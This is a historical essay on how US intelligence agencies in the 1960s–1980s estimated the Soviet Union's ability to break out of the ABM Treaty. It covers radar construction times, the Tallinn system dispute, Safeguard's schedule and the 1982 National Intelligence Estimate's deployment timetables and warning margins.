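# US Estimates of a Soviet Missile-Defense Breakout in the 1980s and the Warning Time Given by Radar Construction

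## Missile defense, the ABM Treaty and what breakout means

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Through the 1980s, US intelligence agencies and the Pentagon tried to estimate how quickly the Soviet Union could abandon the treaty and build a nationwide defense, and how much warning the United States would get. Much of the argument was about large radars, which took years to build and were hard to hide from satellites, so analysts expected their construction to give the warning.

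Even a purely defensive system caused worry because it could weaken deterrence. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, a mid-1980s account of the treaty and its origins, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara began arguing in 1964 that the United States should be able to absorb an all-out Soviet first strike and still destroy a large fraction of Soviet cities and industry. He expected the Soviet Union to acquire the same ability and thought neither side would then attack. A defense that stopped some of the retaliating missiles would make that destruction less certain, and the other side would probably build more missiles to compensate.

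A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, issued by the Director of Central Intelligence. The central one on this subject is *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982), a once-secret document that the CIA later released with passages removed. Participants included the CIA; the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which served the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR); the National Security Agency; the Energy Department's intelligence office; and the intelligence staffs of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. When an agency disagreed with the main text, the drafters printed its dissent as an "alternative view" and named the dissenting office in a footnote. According to the main text, the Soviet Union had a fair chance of having a defense by the late 1980s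 or early 1990s that would alter the nuclear relationship, if it chose to build one. The head of INR held that no such capability would exist within the decade.

### The parts of a missile defense

Once a long-range missile's engines burn out, its warheads coast through space and come down on their targets at several kilometers per second. A defense has to find the warheads, work out where each one is going, assign interceptors, and steer the interceptors close enough to destroy the warheads. In the systems of the 1970s and 1980s, ground radars and their computers did nearly all of this except destroy the warheads. The US interceptors carried nuclear warheads so that they could destroy an incoming warhead without hitting it.

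The United States built and briefly operated a missile-defense system called Safeguard. As the National Academies describe it, a "perimeter acquisition radar" would detect an incoming warhead several thousand miles from its target and predict its path. A second radar, at the missile site, would then track the warhead and guide the interceptors. The computers would have roughly 10 to 20 minutes to tell warheads from decoys, predict trajectories, allocate interceptors and detonate them at the right moment, perhaps while nuclear explosions were blinding the radars. The Spartan interceptor, which had a range of several hundred kilometers and a multimegaton warhead, was for intercepts above the atmosphere. The Sprint interceptor had a range of only 40 kilometers but accelerated very fast. It was meant to hit warheads lower down, after the air had stripped away the light decoys and chaff (clouds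 of radar-reflecting wire) that an attacker might send with them.

Radar names vary from system to system, so the radars are easier to distinguish by their jobs. An early-warning radar detects an attack at long range. Battle management means tracking incoming warheads and assigning interceptors to them across a whole defended area. An engagement radar is a smaller radar at a launch site that follows a target and helps guide the interceptor to it. In Safeguard, the missile site radar handled both battle management and interceptor guidance. Around Moscow, the Soviet Union divided this work between two large radars, which US analysts called Dog House and Cat House, and engagement radars at four launch sites. The two large radars found and tracked the targets.

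One radar can do more than one of these jobs, and this overlap caused much of the later trouble. A large phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, without turning its antenna, and can track many objects at long range. One built at the border to warn of an attack also produces tracks that a missile defense could use. Tracking data passed from a distant large radar to the engagement radar, which guides the interceptor, is called handover data. Without it, the engagement radar has to search the sky for its target. The agencies behind the CIA's 1982 estimate disagreed about how well the small Soviet engagement radar Flat Twin could work without handover data, but they all agreed that a nationwide defense would work best with it.

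These parts take very different times to build. The Soviet Union was developing what US analysts called a rapidly deployable system, with transportable engagement radars and above-ground launchers. The agencies thought that a site could be built in months. Underground silos took longer, and the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could finish a 500-launcher defense of Moscow several years sooner without them. Interceptors and engagement radars are made in factories, so the rate of production matters as much as the time needed to make one. A nationwide defense needs a great many sites, so it could take much longer to build than a single site. The agencies did not expect crews, communications or nuclear material to delay the work. Each of the big tracking radars was a large fixed building full of electronics and took years to build.

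### What the treaty allowed and banned

In the 1972 Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (the ABM Treaty), each side promised not to deploy a defense of its national territory and not to "provide a base for such a defense". The second promise covers preparations, so a government could in principle break it without fielding any extra interceptors.

The treaty allowed a token defense. At first each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A Protocol of 3 July 1974 cut this to one area per country (United Nations Treaty Series, 1977). The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow. The United States had chosen a missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but by 1975 it had shut that site down because it saw little military use in it. A hundred interceptors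 offered little protection against an arsenal of thousands of warheads. The agencies judged in 1982 that the improved Moscow system could defend critical targets against some tens of warheads, but that a large attack would quickly exhaust it.

Most of the remaining articles block quick ways of expanding the permitted site into a national system. Neither side could develop, test or deploy missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, or have launchers that reloaded rapidly. The treaty also barred both sides from giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, which was a concern because the Soviet Union had so many anti-aircraft missiles.

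The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. The accompanying *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) barred both sides from building any other phased-array radar whose average power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square meters, exceeded three million. The exceptions were radars at permitted ABM sites and test ranges, and radars for tracking objects in space or verifying treaties.

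A radar on the border that faces outward detects little over the interior, where a nationwide defense would do much of its tracking. Negotiators had focused on radars partly because they took so long to build. The hardest case for the treaty's rule on where radars could be placed came in 1983, when the United States found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia.

Each side monitored the other by "national technical means", meaning reconnaissance satellites and other remote collection. Both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately conceal their activities, though neither had to change its existing construction practices to make monitoring easier. They took questions about each other's conduct to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. These arrangements worked better for detecting large construction projects than for counting interceptors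 inside a factory.

### What breakout means

Breakout is a move from treaty limits to a prohibited capability faster than the other side can respond. In discussions of the ABM Treaty, people often confused the speed of such a move with its legal form, which is a separate matter.

Article XV allowed either side to withdraw lawfully from the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events, which it had to specify, had jeopardized its supreme interests. Six months is short compared with the time it takes to build a large radar, or to design and field a new missile in response. A country that had prepared before giving notice could therefore field its defenses before its rival was able to respond, whereas starting construction only after notice would give the rival years to react.

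Open abrogation means repudiating the treaty without following that procedure. It is unlawful, but the other party knows it has happened. The agencies expected that Soviet leaders who did this would blame the United States, either by claiming that it was about to abrogate first or by pointing to new US weapons.

A slow buildup is harder to classify. A government can modernize its one permitted site, build early-warning radars where the treaty allows them and improve its anti-aircraft missiles, and each step may be legal or at least arguably so. It has not broken out, but it would have less left to do if it chose to. Much of what US analysts saw in 1982 fit this pattern. They could not say with any certainty whether the Soviet Union was preparing to exceed the treaty's limits, but they concluded that the Soviets were "steadily improving their ability to exercise options" for a widespread defense.

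The case that worried people most combined these, with a long period of lawful accumulation followed by a short, open rush to deploy. The Army's intelligence chief came close to describing it in his alternative view to the CIA's 1982 estimate. He thought the Soviets were very unlikely to abrogate the treaty in the 1980s, putting the chance at less than 10 percent. But he also thought their program would allow them to deploy defenses widely in only a few years, and that they could outpace the US response, at least initially.

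### Lead times and the warning margin

Whether such a sprint would succeed depends partly on lead time, which is the time from starting to build a component to having it work. If the builders start on every component at once, the system is ready when the slowest one, called the pacing item, is ready, so speeding up the others does not bring the date forward.

Detection delay runs from the first observable step of a breakout until the other government has noticed it and agreed on what it means. Agreeing may take longer than noticing, because a satellite photograph of a foundation does not show for certain what the building is for, and a finished early-warning radar can look much like one meant for battle management. Warning time then runs from recognition of the breakout until the prohibited capability matters militarily. Response time is how long the threatened side needs to field an effective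 answer, such as extra warheads, better decoys or a defense of its own.

Put together, these give a margin:

*margin = building time − detection delay − response time*

Building time here means the period from the first observable step to a militarily significant defense. Warning time is building time minus the detection delay, and the margin is warning time minus the response time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nationwide defense takes 8 years to complete from the first visible construction, and that the other side needs 2 years to see the work and agree on what it is, then 4 years to field a response. The warning time is 6 years and the margin is 8 − 2 − 4 = 2 years, so the response is in place two years before the defense works. A negative margin would mean a period in which the defense worked and the response was not ready.

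The margin is a small difference between larger numbers that are all uncertain, so modest errors can eliminate it. If the building time is actually 7 years and the detection delay is 3 years, no margin remains.

It also depends on what "militarily significant" means, which is a judgment about war. In the CIA's 1982 estimate, a "widespread" or "nationwide" defense meant one that protected key military, leadership and industrial targets but left many less important areas uncovered. The agencies doubted that Soviet leaders would have high confidence in such a defense against a full-scale US attack, but thought they might value it considerably against the ragged retaliation that would follow a successful Soviet first strike. An analyst who considers only that retaliation will set a lower threshold for military significance, and so will estimate that the same construction of radars and launchers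 would reach it sooner.

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the large radars take 8 years to build and everything else takes only 5. If the country has already built the radars for early warning, the remaining building time is 5 years, and the margin becomes 5 − 2 − 4 = −1 year. This happens even though the launchers take as long to build as before and the satellites are just as good at finding them.

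Starting the clock with the radars, which were visible all along, does not change the result. Suppose work on the radars began 3 years before work on the launch sites, so that everything is ready in year 8, and the other side recognizes the breakout in year 5, 2 years after the launch sites appear. Counting from the first radar gives 8 − 5 − 4, which is again −1. The earlier start adds 3 years to the construction time, but it also adds 3 years to the detection delay, because nobody could treat a permitted radar as proof of a breakout.

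A partial stock of radars helps the builder less than a complete one. If a nationwide defense needs even one more radar that takes 8 years to build, the full system is still 8 years away, although regions covered by existing radars could have a working defense sooner.

In 1982 US intelligence agencies counted 15 older early-warning radars, called Hen House, around the edge of the Soviet Union, five newer and better ones in operation or under construction, and two large radars at Moscow. According to the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, US negotiators told their Soviet counterparts in July 1970, before the treaty existed, that the Hen House radars had "a significant ABM potential", and that the United States would regard any strengthening of the anti-aircraft defenses around them as inconsistent with an agreement. By 1982 every agency accepted that the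 large radars on the border could technically supply tracking data to a widespread defense, but they disagreed about whether Soviet commanders could rely on them in a nuclear war. If they could, the radars, which were the slowest part of such a defense to build, were already largely in place. Otherwise, the Soviet Union would have to build new ones in the interior, where US satellites would be looking for them.

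## Why radars became the warning sign, 1964–1972

The agencies' 1982 argument about border radars had a precedent. From 1964 to about 1971 they disagreed over whether a new Soviet missile, then being deployed at dozens of sites, could stop ballistic missile warheads. They could count the launchers by satellite but could not see what the missile did, so much of the argument was about which radars it would work with. In the same years the United States was building large radars of its own and learning how long that took.

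### The Hen House radars and the Moscow system

US analysts found the large Soviet radars before they found any missiles that could use them. In April 1960 a U-2 spy plane photographed two large phased-array radars under construction at Sary Shagan, a missile-defense test center in Soviet Central Asia. *An enigma behind the curtain*, Manteuffel's history based on declassified documents, reports that a Soviet nuclear test near the site in October 1961 disturbed the upper atmosphere, which temporarily reflected radio signals to US monitoring stations outside the Soviet Union. The signals confirmed analysts' suspicion that the radars tracked ballistic missiles. Analysts named one type of radar Hen House.

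Analysts could make elaborate guesses from a radar and its signals. An analyst named Tauss designed a hypothetical interceptor system around the appearance and signals of the Hen House at Sary Shagan, then had it tested mathematically to show that it would perform well enough. Sayre Stevens of the CIA objected in *'Foretesting' ABM Systems*, arguing that technical intelligence must be content with setting the limits of what a foreign weapon might be. A design that works on paper does not show that the Soviet Union was building it.

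By 1967 the agencies knew more about the Moscow system, which they described in that year's National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*. Hen House radars at Olenegorsk and Skrunda, in the northwestern Soviet Union, would detect and track incoming warheads. The Dog House radar, about 65 kilometers southwest of Moscow, would then sort the targets, and engagement radars called Triads would guide the interceptor, which US analysts called Galosh. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to finish 96 launchers by 1971, but it eventually built 64.

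The agencies also saw large gaps in the system. Missiles from US Polaris submarines could approach from behind the northern Hen House radars. No part of the system seemed able to withstand nuclear bursts, and the Hen House radars were especially vulnerable. The agencies found no radars covering the central and eastern Soviet Union or the rest of the Polaris threat, and no launchers outside the Moscow area. They thought Soviet leaders had probably not yet decided on a national system. If the leaders did expand the defense, the agencies expected them to start with more launchers and forward radars for Moscow.

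New radars could also change an estimate without any new interceptors. In the Department of Defense's *Soviet ABM Developments* (1969), the Deputy Secretary of Defense reported to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, on how well the Moscow system could handle a Chinese attack. He wrote that the main change since the 1968 estimate concerned the newest Hen House radars.

### The Tallinn dispute

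In July 1964, film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite showed unfamiliar launch sites near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, and near Cherepovets, between Leningrad and Moscow. US intelligence issued an alert four days after recovering the film. The Tallinn site had positions for five batteries of six launchers each, but no missiles or radars yet. That December, the intelligence agencies agreed that it was too early to say what the "Tallinn system" was for.

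A year later the agencies disagreed about what the system was for. In the CIA's *NIE 11-3-65*, the intelligence chiefs of the DIA, the Army and the Air Force held that the evidence did not allow a confident judgment. According to Manteuffel, they thought missile defense was the more likely purpose, while the main text judged that the system had little or no ability against ballistic missiles. Smith points out in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, a retrospective on the agency's work, that both sides were using the same data.

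Whether the Tallinn system had any missile-defense capability was an urgent question because of the system's size. The Moscow system had too few interceptors to do much against hundreds of US missiles, but the Soviet Union eventually deployed the Tallinn system at more than 100 locations, each with 18 to 30 launchers. With that many launchers, even a modest missile-defense capability might have mattered.

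The CIA's case rested partly on radars. The Tallinn sites had mechanically steered radars much like those of earlier anti-aircraft missiles. CIA analysts argued that a missile defense needed large electronically steered radars like those at Moscow, and that many Tallinn sites were outside the coverage of those radars. The military agencies replied that the lack of outside radar data would seriously weaken defense of a wide area, but a site might still use its own radar to protect nearby targets.

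In the 1967 estimate, Lieutenant General Joseph Carroll, the director of the DIA, set out what the system would need to work as a missile defense. With nuclear warheads and suitable computers and fire control, he thought, a site could defend itself and targets within about 37 kilometers. To defend a wider area, it would also need tracking data from radars such as Hen House and Dog House, a central command system and communications links. Even then, only about 30 of the complexes could defend a wider area, and only against attacks from the north and northwest. Destroying the large radars would end that wider defense. Carroll noted that no additional long-range radars had appeared, and he concluded that the system was probably not a missile defense.

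Major General Wesley Franklin, the acting head of Army intelligence, rated the existing radars more highly. He believed that with Hen House data the system could already stop ballistic missiles over a substantial part of the area where it was deployed. But he accepted that complexes outside the large radars' coverage probably could not defend a wide area. The Navy's intelligence chief thought the whole system had negligible capability against ballistic missiles.

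Only the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General Jack Thomas, thought the system could probably defend wide areas without Hen House or Dog House. He agreed that it would need timely tracking information, but he thought this might come from some of the many Soviet radars whose purpose US analysts had not worked out. That possibility was hard to disprove, because satellites could photograph an antenna but rarely recorded enough of its signal to show what the radar could do. If Thomas was right, the United States could watch for new large radars and still miss a nationwide defense.

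A CIA officer suggested in an internal memo that these positions also followed the services' interests. The Army would operate any American missile defense. The Air Force had to get its own missiles through Soviet defenses and stood to gain a new missile, Minuteman III, to do it.

Other evidence eventually weakened the case that the Tallinn system was a missile defense. A photograph from early 1966 had seemed to show a wingless missile with a cluster of boosters, which suggested an interceptor for use in space. In August 1967 the CIA reported that a shadow had misled its analysts and that the missile had wings, which are useful only in the atmosphere. The agency had also found no facilities at the sites for handling nuclear warheads, which most analysts thought a missile defense would need. The layout of the sites looked like a barrier against aircraft.

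In 1968 the dissenters, the Army and the Air Force, agreed that the Soviet Union had very probably designed the system against aircraft, air-to-surface missiles and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. They still suspected that some sites had a wider missile-defense role, because they could not see why the Soviet Union would spend so much on air defense when missiles were the larger threat. By the 1971 estimate they had stopped objecting. The Soviet Union later exported the system's missile, the SA-5, to several countries, and NATO acquired some in 1990, when East Germany became part of a unified Germany. Manteuffel concludes from this later evidence that the SA-5 could not intercept ballistic missiles.

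US intelligence noticed the construction within days but took about seven years to agree on what it was. In November 1964, without waiting for that agreement, the US government decided to deploy multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets and could exhaust a defense by sheer numbers. Manteuffel argues that the Tallinn discovery was a major reason the defense establishment embraced MIRVs. The first Minuteman III missiles with MIRVs became operational in 1970, so the response took about six years even with high priority.

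It also turned out to be larger than the Soviet defense required. *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), an internal Pentagon analysis, compared successive projections and found that they had fallen sharply since late 1965. Colonel Wood concluded that the United States had planned its forces against a much larger Soviet missile defense than it now expected.

### How long the Safeguard radars took

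The Safeguard site in North Dakota provides a measured lead time for radars of this kind. According to *Safeguard Construction*, an account adapted from an Army engineering history, excavation began on 6 April 1970 for both the perimeter acquisition radar and the missile site radar, which handled battle management. The two radars were 12 miles apart.

The later dates come mainly from two chapters of Bell Laboratories' technical history of the project, *Chapter 8. Perimeter Acquisition Radar* and *Chapter 7. Missile Site Radar*. The second building's handover date comes from the Historic American Engineering Record's *Stanley R. Mickelsen Safeguard Complex, Missile Site Control Building*.

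| Milestone | Perimeter acquisition radar | Missile site radar |
|---|---|---|
| Excavation begins | 6 April 1970 | 6 April 1970 |
| Building ready for equipment | 21 August 1972 | 3 January 1973 |
| First sign of operation | August 1973 (tracks a satellite) | Early 1973 (power on) |
| Equipment ready | 27 September 1974 | 27 September 1974 |
| Initial operation | April 1975 | 1 April 1975 |

The radars took almost exactly five years from excavation to initial operation. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) dates the site's full operation to 1 October 1975, five and a half years after excavation began.

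Constructing the buildings took only about half of the five years. The North Dakota climate caused the first delays at the missile site radar. The contractor feared that freezing weather would stop work in late 1970, so crews worked two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week, to close in the lower floors. Labor disputes, rain and springtime weight limits on the highways slowed them in 1971. The steel rings that would hold the four antennas arrived late, in May 1972. Builders had left holes for them in the upper walls and could not pour the surrounding concrete until they had assembled each ring and aligned it to within a few hundredths of an inch.

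The electronics, software and testing came after that. At the perimeter acquisition radar, engineers spent just over two years on tests from the time the building was ready until the equipment was ready. They then had to show that the radar worked with the missile site radar and the command center in Colorado. Bell Laboratories had decided not to build a full prototype of the perimeter radar because it thought much of the design was "off the shelf". It later judged that this decision may have been satisfactory for the hardware but caused severe problems in designing the whole system. The missile site radar did have a prototype, on Meck Island in the Pacific.

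Five years was not necessarily the shortest time physically possible. One building was ready more than four months before the other, yet both radars reached equipment readiness on the same day, which suggests that the schedule for the whole system set the pace. The site became fully operational on the date the Army had set four years earlier. A government preparing to break a treaty might accept higher costs and less testing to go faster. These dates also do not show that the radars determined how soon the system could be ready, because they do not indicate how soon the interceptors could have been ready without them.

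The figure also depends on the starting date. Bell Laboratories had set the first requirements for the perimeter radar by October 1966, eight and a half years before it began operating. A few months later it had to raise the radar's frequency because nuclear explosions would have blinded the original design more severely. Design studies for the missile site radar began in January 1964, more than 11 years before operation. A satellite would not have seen any of that early work, and a country copying a radar it had already designed could skip most of it. In 1970 the United States began a second perimeter radar, in Montana, at the same time as the first, but it stopped work there in 1972 because of the arms agreements with the Soviet Union.

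### The argument for limiting radars

In its analysis of the ABM Treaty, the State Department said the ban on preparing a base for a nationwide defense covered missile-defense radars and radars built for other purposes that could serve the same function. The limit on large phased-array radars, it said, was meant to stop either side from accumulating such a base by building radars ostensibly for other purposes.

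That explains the prohibition. The argument that it would also give the United States time to respond depends on three more claims: large radars are slow to build, satellites will see them, and a nationwide defense cannot work without them. Officials had made parts of this argument during the 1960s, often while debating other issues.

Safeguard was direct evidence that the radars were slow to build. When the two governments signed the treaty on 26 May 1972, crews in North Dakota had been working for more than two years, and neither radar building was ready for its equipment. US officials also saw an advantage in having such radars early. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared that May, listed as one benefit of the agreement that the Grand Forks radars would provide "an early radar base" for later defenses of missile silos.

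There was also good reason to think satellites would see new radars. The perimeter radar in North Dakota stood 39 meters high and contained more than 44,000 cubic meters of concrete. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, US officials seem to have become confident by the late 1960s that satellites could detect any new Soviet weapons that might violate treaty limits. In 1967 the agencies expected to identify any new Soviet short-range interceptor at least two years before it became operational.

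Observers could see a radar more easily than they could determine its purpose. In 1967 the agencies believed that the Hen House radars at Olenegorsk and Skrunda and the Dog House radar could track satellites as well as warheads. The treaty exempted space-tracking radars, so either side could build a large radar and claim that it was for tracking objects in space.

The 1960s dispute bore most directly on whether a nationwide defense needed large radars. The CIA and Carroll thought the Tallinn system could not defend wide areas without them, and Franklin largely agreed, but Thomas doubted that they were necessary. His view had disappeared from the estimates by 1971. However, the agencies had settled only what the SA-5 could do as deployed, and had not shown that every possible defense would need new large radars.

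In his 1969 analysis, Colonel Wood also considered the risk that the Soviets would convert the SA-5 into a missile defense. He thought this very unlikely, but listed it among the few developments that could change Soviet capabilities relatively quickly. The launchers were already in place, so satellites would have had much less new construction to find. In 1967 the agencies had judged that a conversion would require a new missile, a new fire-control radar and tracking data from other systems. The missile and fire-control radar could come from factories, but the tracking data would probably have to come from large radars, possibly including the early-warning radars that the treaty still allowed on the border.

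## The 1982 intelligence estimate and its timetable

In June 1981 Richard Allen, President Reagan's national security adviser, asked for a new study of Soviet missile defense. The ABM Treaty was due for review in 1982. In *The Soviet ABM Program*, Allen (1981) told William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, that officials in the intelligence agencies and elsewhere in the administration disagreed about the purpose of Soviet missile-defense research. Some thought the agencies' analysis was inadequate. Allen was worried about a Soviet "breakout" and wanted the agencies to re-examine their assumptions and air their differences fully.

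The agencies hoped to finish by early November 1981 but took until October 1982. By then, what had begun as an interagency memorandum had become the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense*. To estimate how fast the Soviet Union could build a widespread defense, the agencies imagined several deployments of different sizes. For each, they judged which parts would take longest to build, then counted forward from an assumed decision date.

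### The rapidly deployable system

The agencies assumed that defenses outside Moscow would use a system the Soviet Union was already developing, with two small radars at each launch site. The Flat Twin was the engagement radar, and the Pawn Shop helped guide the interceptor. Military Periscope's *Flat Twin radar*, an entry in a weapons database, says the Flat Twin came in modules that crews could move by truck, rail or aircraft. They reportedly needed six to eight weeks to dismantle it, move it and reassemble it at a prepared site. The Pawn Shop was also modular, with housing that Military Periscope's *Pawn Shop missile guidance radar* describes as van-like.

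The aboveground launchers could fire two kinds of interceptor. A long-range missile, stored in a canister, would hit warheads above the atmosphere, and a shorter-range one that accelerated very fast, like the American Sprint, would try to hit those that got through. The CIA estimated in 1982 that a site could be ready in months. That is longer than the reported six to eight weeks, but that figure excludes site preparation.

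The agencies disagreed about how many Flat Twins a site would need. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence thought that a single radar working without handover data would have almost no practical capability, so each site or defended region would need many of them. The DIA and Army intelligence thought one radar could cover a useful sector by itself. The number affected the timetable as well as the performance, because factories would take longer to equip the sites if each site needed several radars.

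A later description suggests the Soviet designers had fairly modest aims. According to *S-225 / ABM-2*, a page on the defense website GlobalSecurity, they developed the system between 1965 and 1978 to intercept one or two warheads. They also planned to give it target data from early-warning radars near Murmansk and in Latvia.

The Soviet Union was still testing the SH-08, a fast-accelerating interceptor apparently intended to defend Moscow. The CIA's *Moscow ABM System and Related RDT&E and Missile Early Warning Facilities* (1983), a report based on satellite photographs, lists 19 launches from April 1978 to June 1983, none of them in 1982. The agencies noted that the Soviet Union had previously started deploying missile defenses before it finished testing them, so the unfinished tests did not rule out an early decision to deploy.

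### Four deployments and three schedules

The smallest deployment in the CIA's 1982 estimate was an expanded defense of Moscow with 500 launchers. The other three kept those 500 and added aboveground launchers elsewhere: 900 in the western USSR (1,400 in total), or either 1,500 (2,000 in total) or 3,000 (3,500 in total) across the whole country. The agencies chose these numbers to represent different levels of effort. They had not calculated how many launchers the Soviet Union would need to stop a particular attack, and they advised readers to pay more attention to the pace of deployment than to its final size.

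The agencies assumed that Soviet leaders would give the program high priority and make the necessary production decisions during 1982. The first launchers above the treaty limit would then appear in about 1985. The agencies said they had picked 1982 arbitrarily. If Soviet leaders had already decided, deployment could reach its peak rate a year or two earlier, and a later decision would presumably delay every date.

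The agencies could not agree on what would delay deployment, so they drew up three schedules, which they called forces. In Force A, the pace depended on how fast the Soviet Union could produce engagement radars and set up launch sites. Any deployment beyond the western USSR also had to wait for a network of new large radars. Force B kept the limits on engagement radars and launch sites but assumed that the large radars already operating or under construction would be enough. Force C also relied on those radars and assumed that factories could produce engagement radars as quickly as crews could build launch sites.

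| Deployment | Force A | Force B | Force C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 launchers at Moscow | 1991 | 1989–91 | 1988 |
| 1,400 launchers, Moscow and western USSR | 1991 | 1989–91 | 1988 |
| 2,000 launchers nationwide | 1993 | 1990–92 | 1988 |
| 3,500 launchers nationwide | 2000 | 1995–99 | 1991 |

The first two rows are identical, so adding 900 launchers in the western USSR does not delay completion in any of the schedules, probably because crews could install them while others were still digging silos at Moscow. Silo construction limited how fast work at Moscow could proceed in all three forces, although Force C allowed for some aboveground launchers there.

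The 2,000-launcher row matters most because the agencies thought Soviet leaders who abandoned the treaty would aim for a defense of about that size. They expected the Soviets to defend Moscow and other critical targets in the western USSR first, then selected targets east of the Urals. Existing large radars would support the first sites while crews built new radars in the interior. This sequence combines elements of Forces A and B, since the early sites would not have to wait for the new radars.

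### How much delay the large radars added

Comparing Forces A and B shows roughly how much time the new large radars would add. A nationwide defense with 2,000 launchers would be finished in 1993 under Force A and between 1990 and 1992 under Force B, a difference of one to three years. Some of that difference may have other causes. The 1,400-launcher defense does not include the new radar network in either schedule, yet it would be finished in 1991 under Force A and between 1989 and 1991 under Force B. For Force A, the agencies seem to have assumed that the other work would go about as slowly as in the slowest case for Force B.

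If so, the late end of Force B's range is the better comparison. The Moscow and western deployments then finish in 1991 under both schedules. The two nationwide deployments finish one year later under Force A than under Force B, in 1993 rather than 1992 and in 2000 rather than 1999. This suggests that the new radars add about a year.

That figure is uncertain, partly because the agencies gave dates in whole years, so a one-year difference could mean a few months or nearly two years. The western deployment is also an imperfect baseline. If its completion date depended on the Moscow silos, comparing the two dates could miss a difference in how quickly engagement radars would be produced under each schedule. The agencies also thought that the western defense would probably need one new search radar, possibly at Moscow, even though it did not need the interior network.

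It is harder to explain why the interior radars would delay the 3,500-launcher deployment, which would finish in 2000, since the agencies thought crews could probably complete those radars by the early 1990s. Slower production may account for some or all of the gap. For 2,000 launchers, the dates alone are consistent with a radar delay of anywhere from almost nothing to about three years, with one year the most natural reading.

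Even three years is much less than the time needed to build a large radar. The Soviet Union was building one near Pushkino, north of Moscow, to control the city's interceptors. The CIA's 1983 report dates the first ground clearing to May 1978 or earlier, and the radar was still unfinished five years later. New radars would add only a short delay to a nationwide defense because crews could build them alongside the launchers and engagement radars, which would take nearly as long.

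The new radars' value as a warning does not depend on how long they delay the defense. In Force A, satellites could observe large, prohibited radars being built in the interior for years before the defense was complete. Force B would involve no such construction, though it might be completed only a year earlier.

### Factories and the fastest schedule

Engagement-radar production appears to affect the timetable more than the large radars do. In Force C, where it is not a constraint, the 2,000-launcher defense is ready in 1988, two to four years earlier than in Force B, and the 3,500-launcher defense is ready four to eight years earlier. Some of this gain may come from using aboveground launchers at Moscow. Engagement-radar production was also harder for the United States to measure than large-radar construction, because satellites could not easily count small radars inside a factory.

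Force C would require very fast construction. The treaty already allowed 100 launchers, so a 2,000-launcher defense meant adding 1,900. If the first of these appeared in 1985 and the last in 1988, the Soviet Union would have to add more than 600 a year on average, compared with roughly 240 a year in Force A.

Actual construction at Moscow was much slower. Photographs first showed one of the new silos in December 1980. By mid-1983, according to the CIA's 1983 report, 68 were under construction at six sites and none was operational. That is about 27 new starts a year. This is weak evidence of the maximum possible rate, because the treaty capped the total and silos take longer to build than aboveground launchers. The Soviet Union had also previously deployed SA-5 anti-aircraft missiles on a much larger scale, eventually with at least 1,800 launchers.

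The Air Force's intelligence chief thought Force C was implausible because building at that rate would compete seriously with other Soviet military programs. The cost figures in the CIA's 1982 estimate give his objection some support. Over ten years, a 2,000-launcher defense could cost about 25 percent of Soviet spending on strategic defense and about 13 percent of spending on all strategic forces. Keeping to the treaty's 100 launchers would cost about 5 percent and a little over 2 percent of those totals. The agencies cautioned that their methods for estimating Soviet costs were very uncertain. They also thought the expense would not stop Soviet leaders who believed they needed the defense.

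The warning margin, which is building time minus both detection delay and response time, depends heavily on the schedule chosen. If the United States recognizes the breakout as soon as the first extra launchers appear in 1985 and needs six years to respond, the margin for 2,000 launchers is 2 years in Force A, between −1 and 1 year in Force B, and −3 years in Force C. Six years is about how long the United States took to field MIRVs after the 1964 decision.

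Any time spent working out what the launchers were for would shorten these margins. A quicker response would lengthen them and may have been possible, because the United States already had MIRVs in 1982 and might have added warheads or decoys in less than six years. The margins would also be longer if analysts noticed the production decisions before 1985, since the agencies' timetable puts those decisions three years before the first extra launchers appear.

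### What analysts could see

The estimate included a section on the signs that such a deployment would produce, but the CIA removed that section's text and the closing section on key uncertainties before releasing the document. The released version therefore does not show whether the agencies expected to notice new factories, stockpiles of radars or other preparations before the first extra launch sites appeared.

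US monitoring of Moscow gives some indication of how early analysts could detect new interceptor sites. In January 1983, they identified four interceptor silos at a former anti-aircraft site northeast of the city, probably within months of the start of construction. At another site, they expected silos before digging began because crews had removed the old missiles, put up the same panel fence and security building as at the other new sites, and were constructing two similar support buildings.

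The Pushkino radar took longer to identify. The CIA's 1983 report says that construction was not far enough along for analysts to determine the radar's function until July 1980, more than two years after crews began clearing the ground.

These cases probably show monitoring under favorable conditions, because analysts were already watching Moscow closely and the Soviet Union was converting old missile sites there in a repeated pattern. A site with transportable radars and aboveground launchers would require much less digging than a silo site. Analysts might have noticed the first few such sites quickly but still needed more evidence to conclude that a nationwide deployment had begun.

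### How well the defense would work

The completion dates are for deploying the launchers. The agencies did not analyze in detail how much protection the finished system would give. They assessed whether one interceptor could destroy one warhead, but not how the system would perform with many interceptors meeting many warheads at once, which the computers and radars of a nationwide defense would have to manage.

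The agencies thought the Soviet systems could use handover data to intercept nearly all then-current types of US warhead in one-on-one engagements, if no decoys or chaff accompanied the warheads. CIA analysts thought it highly unlikely that the systems could tell warheads from decoys, but the DIA and the Army thought it was possible.

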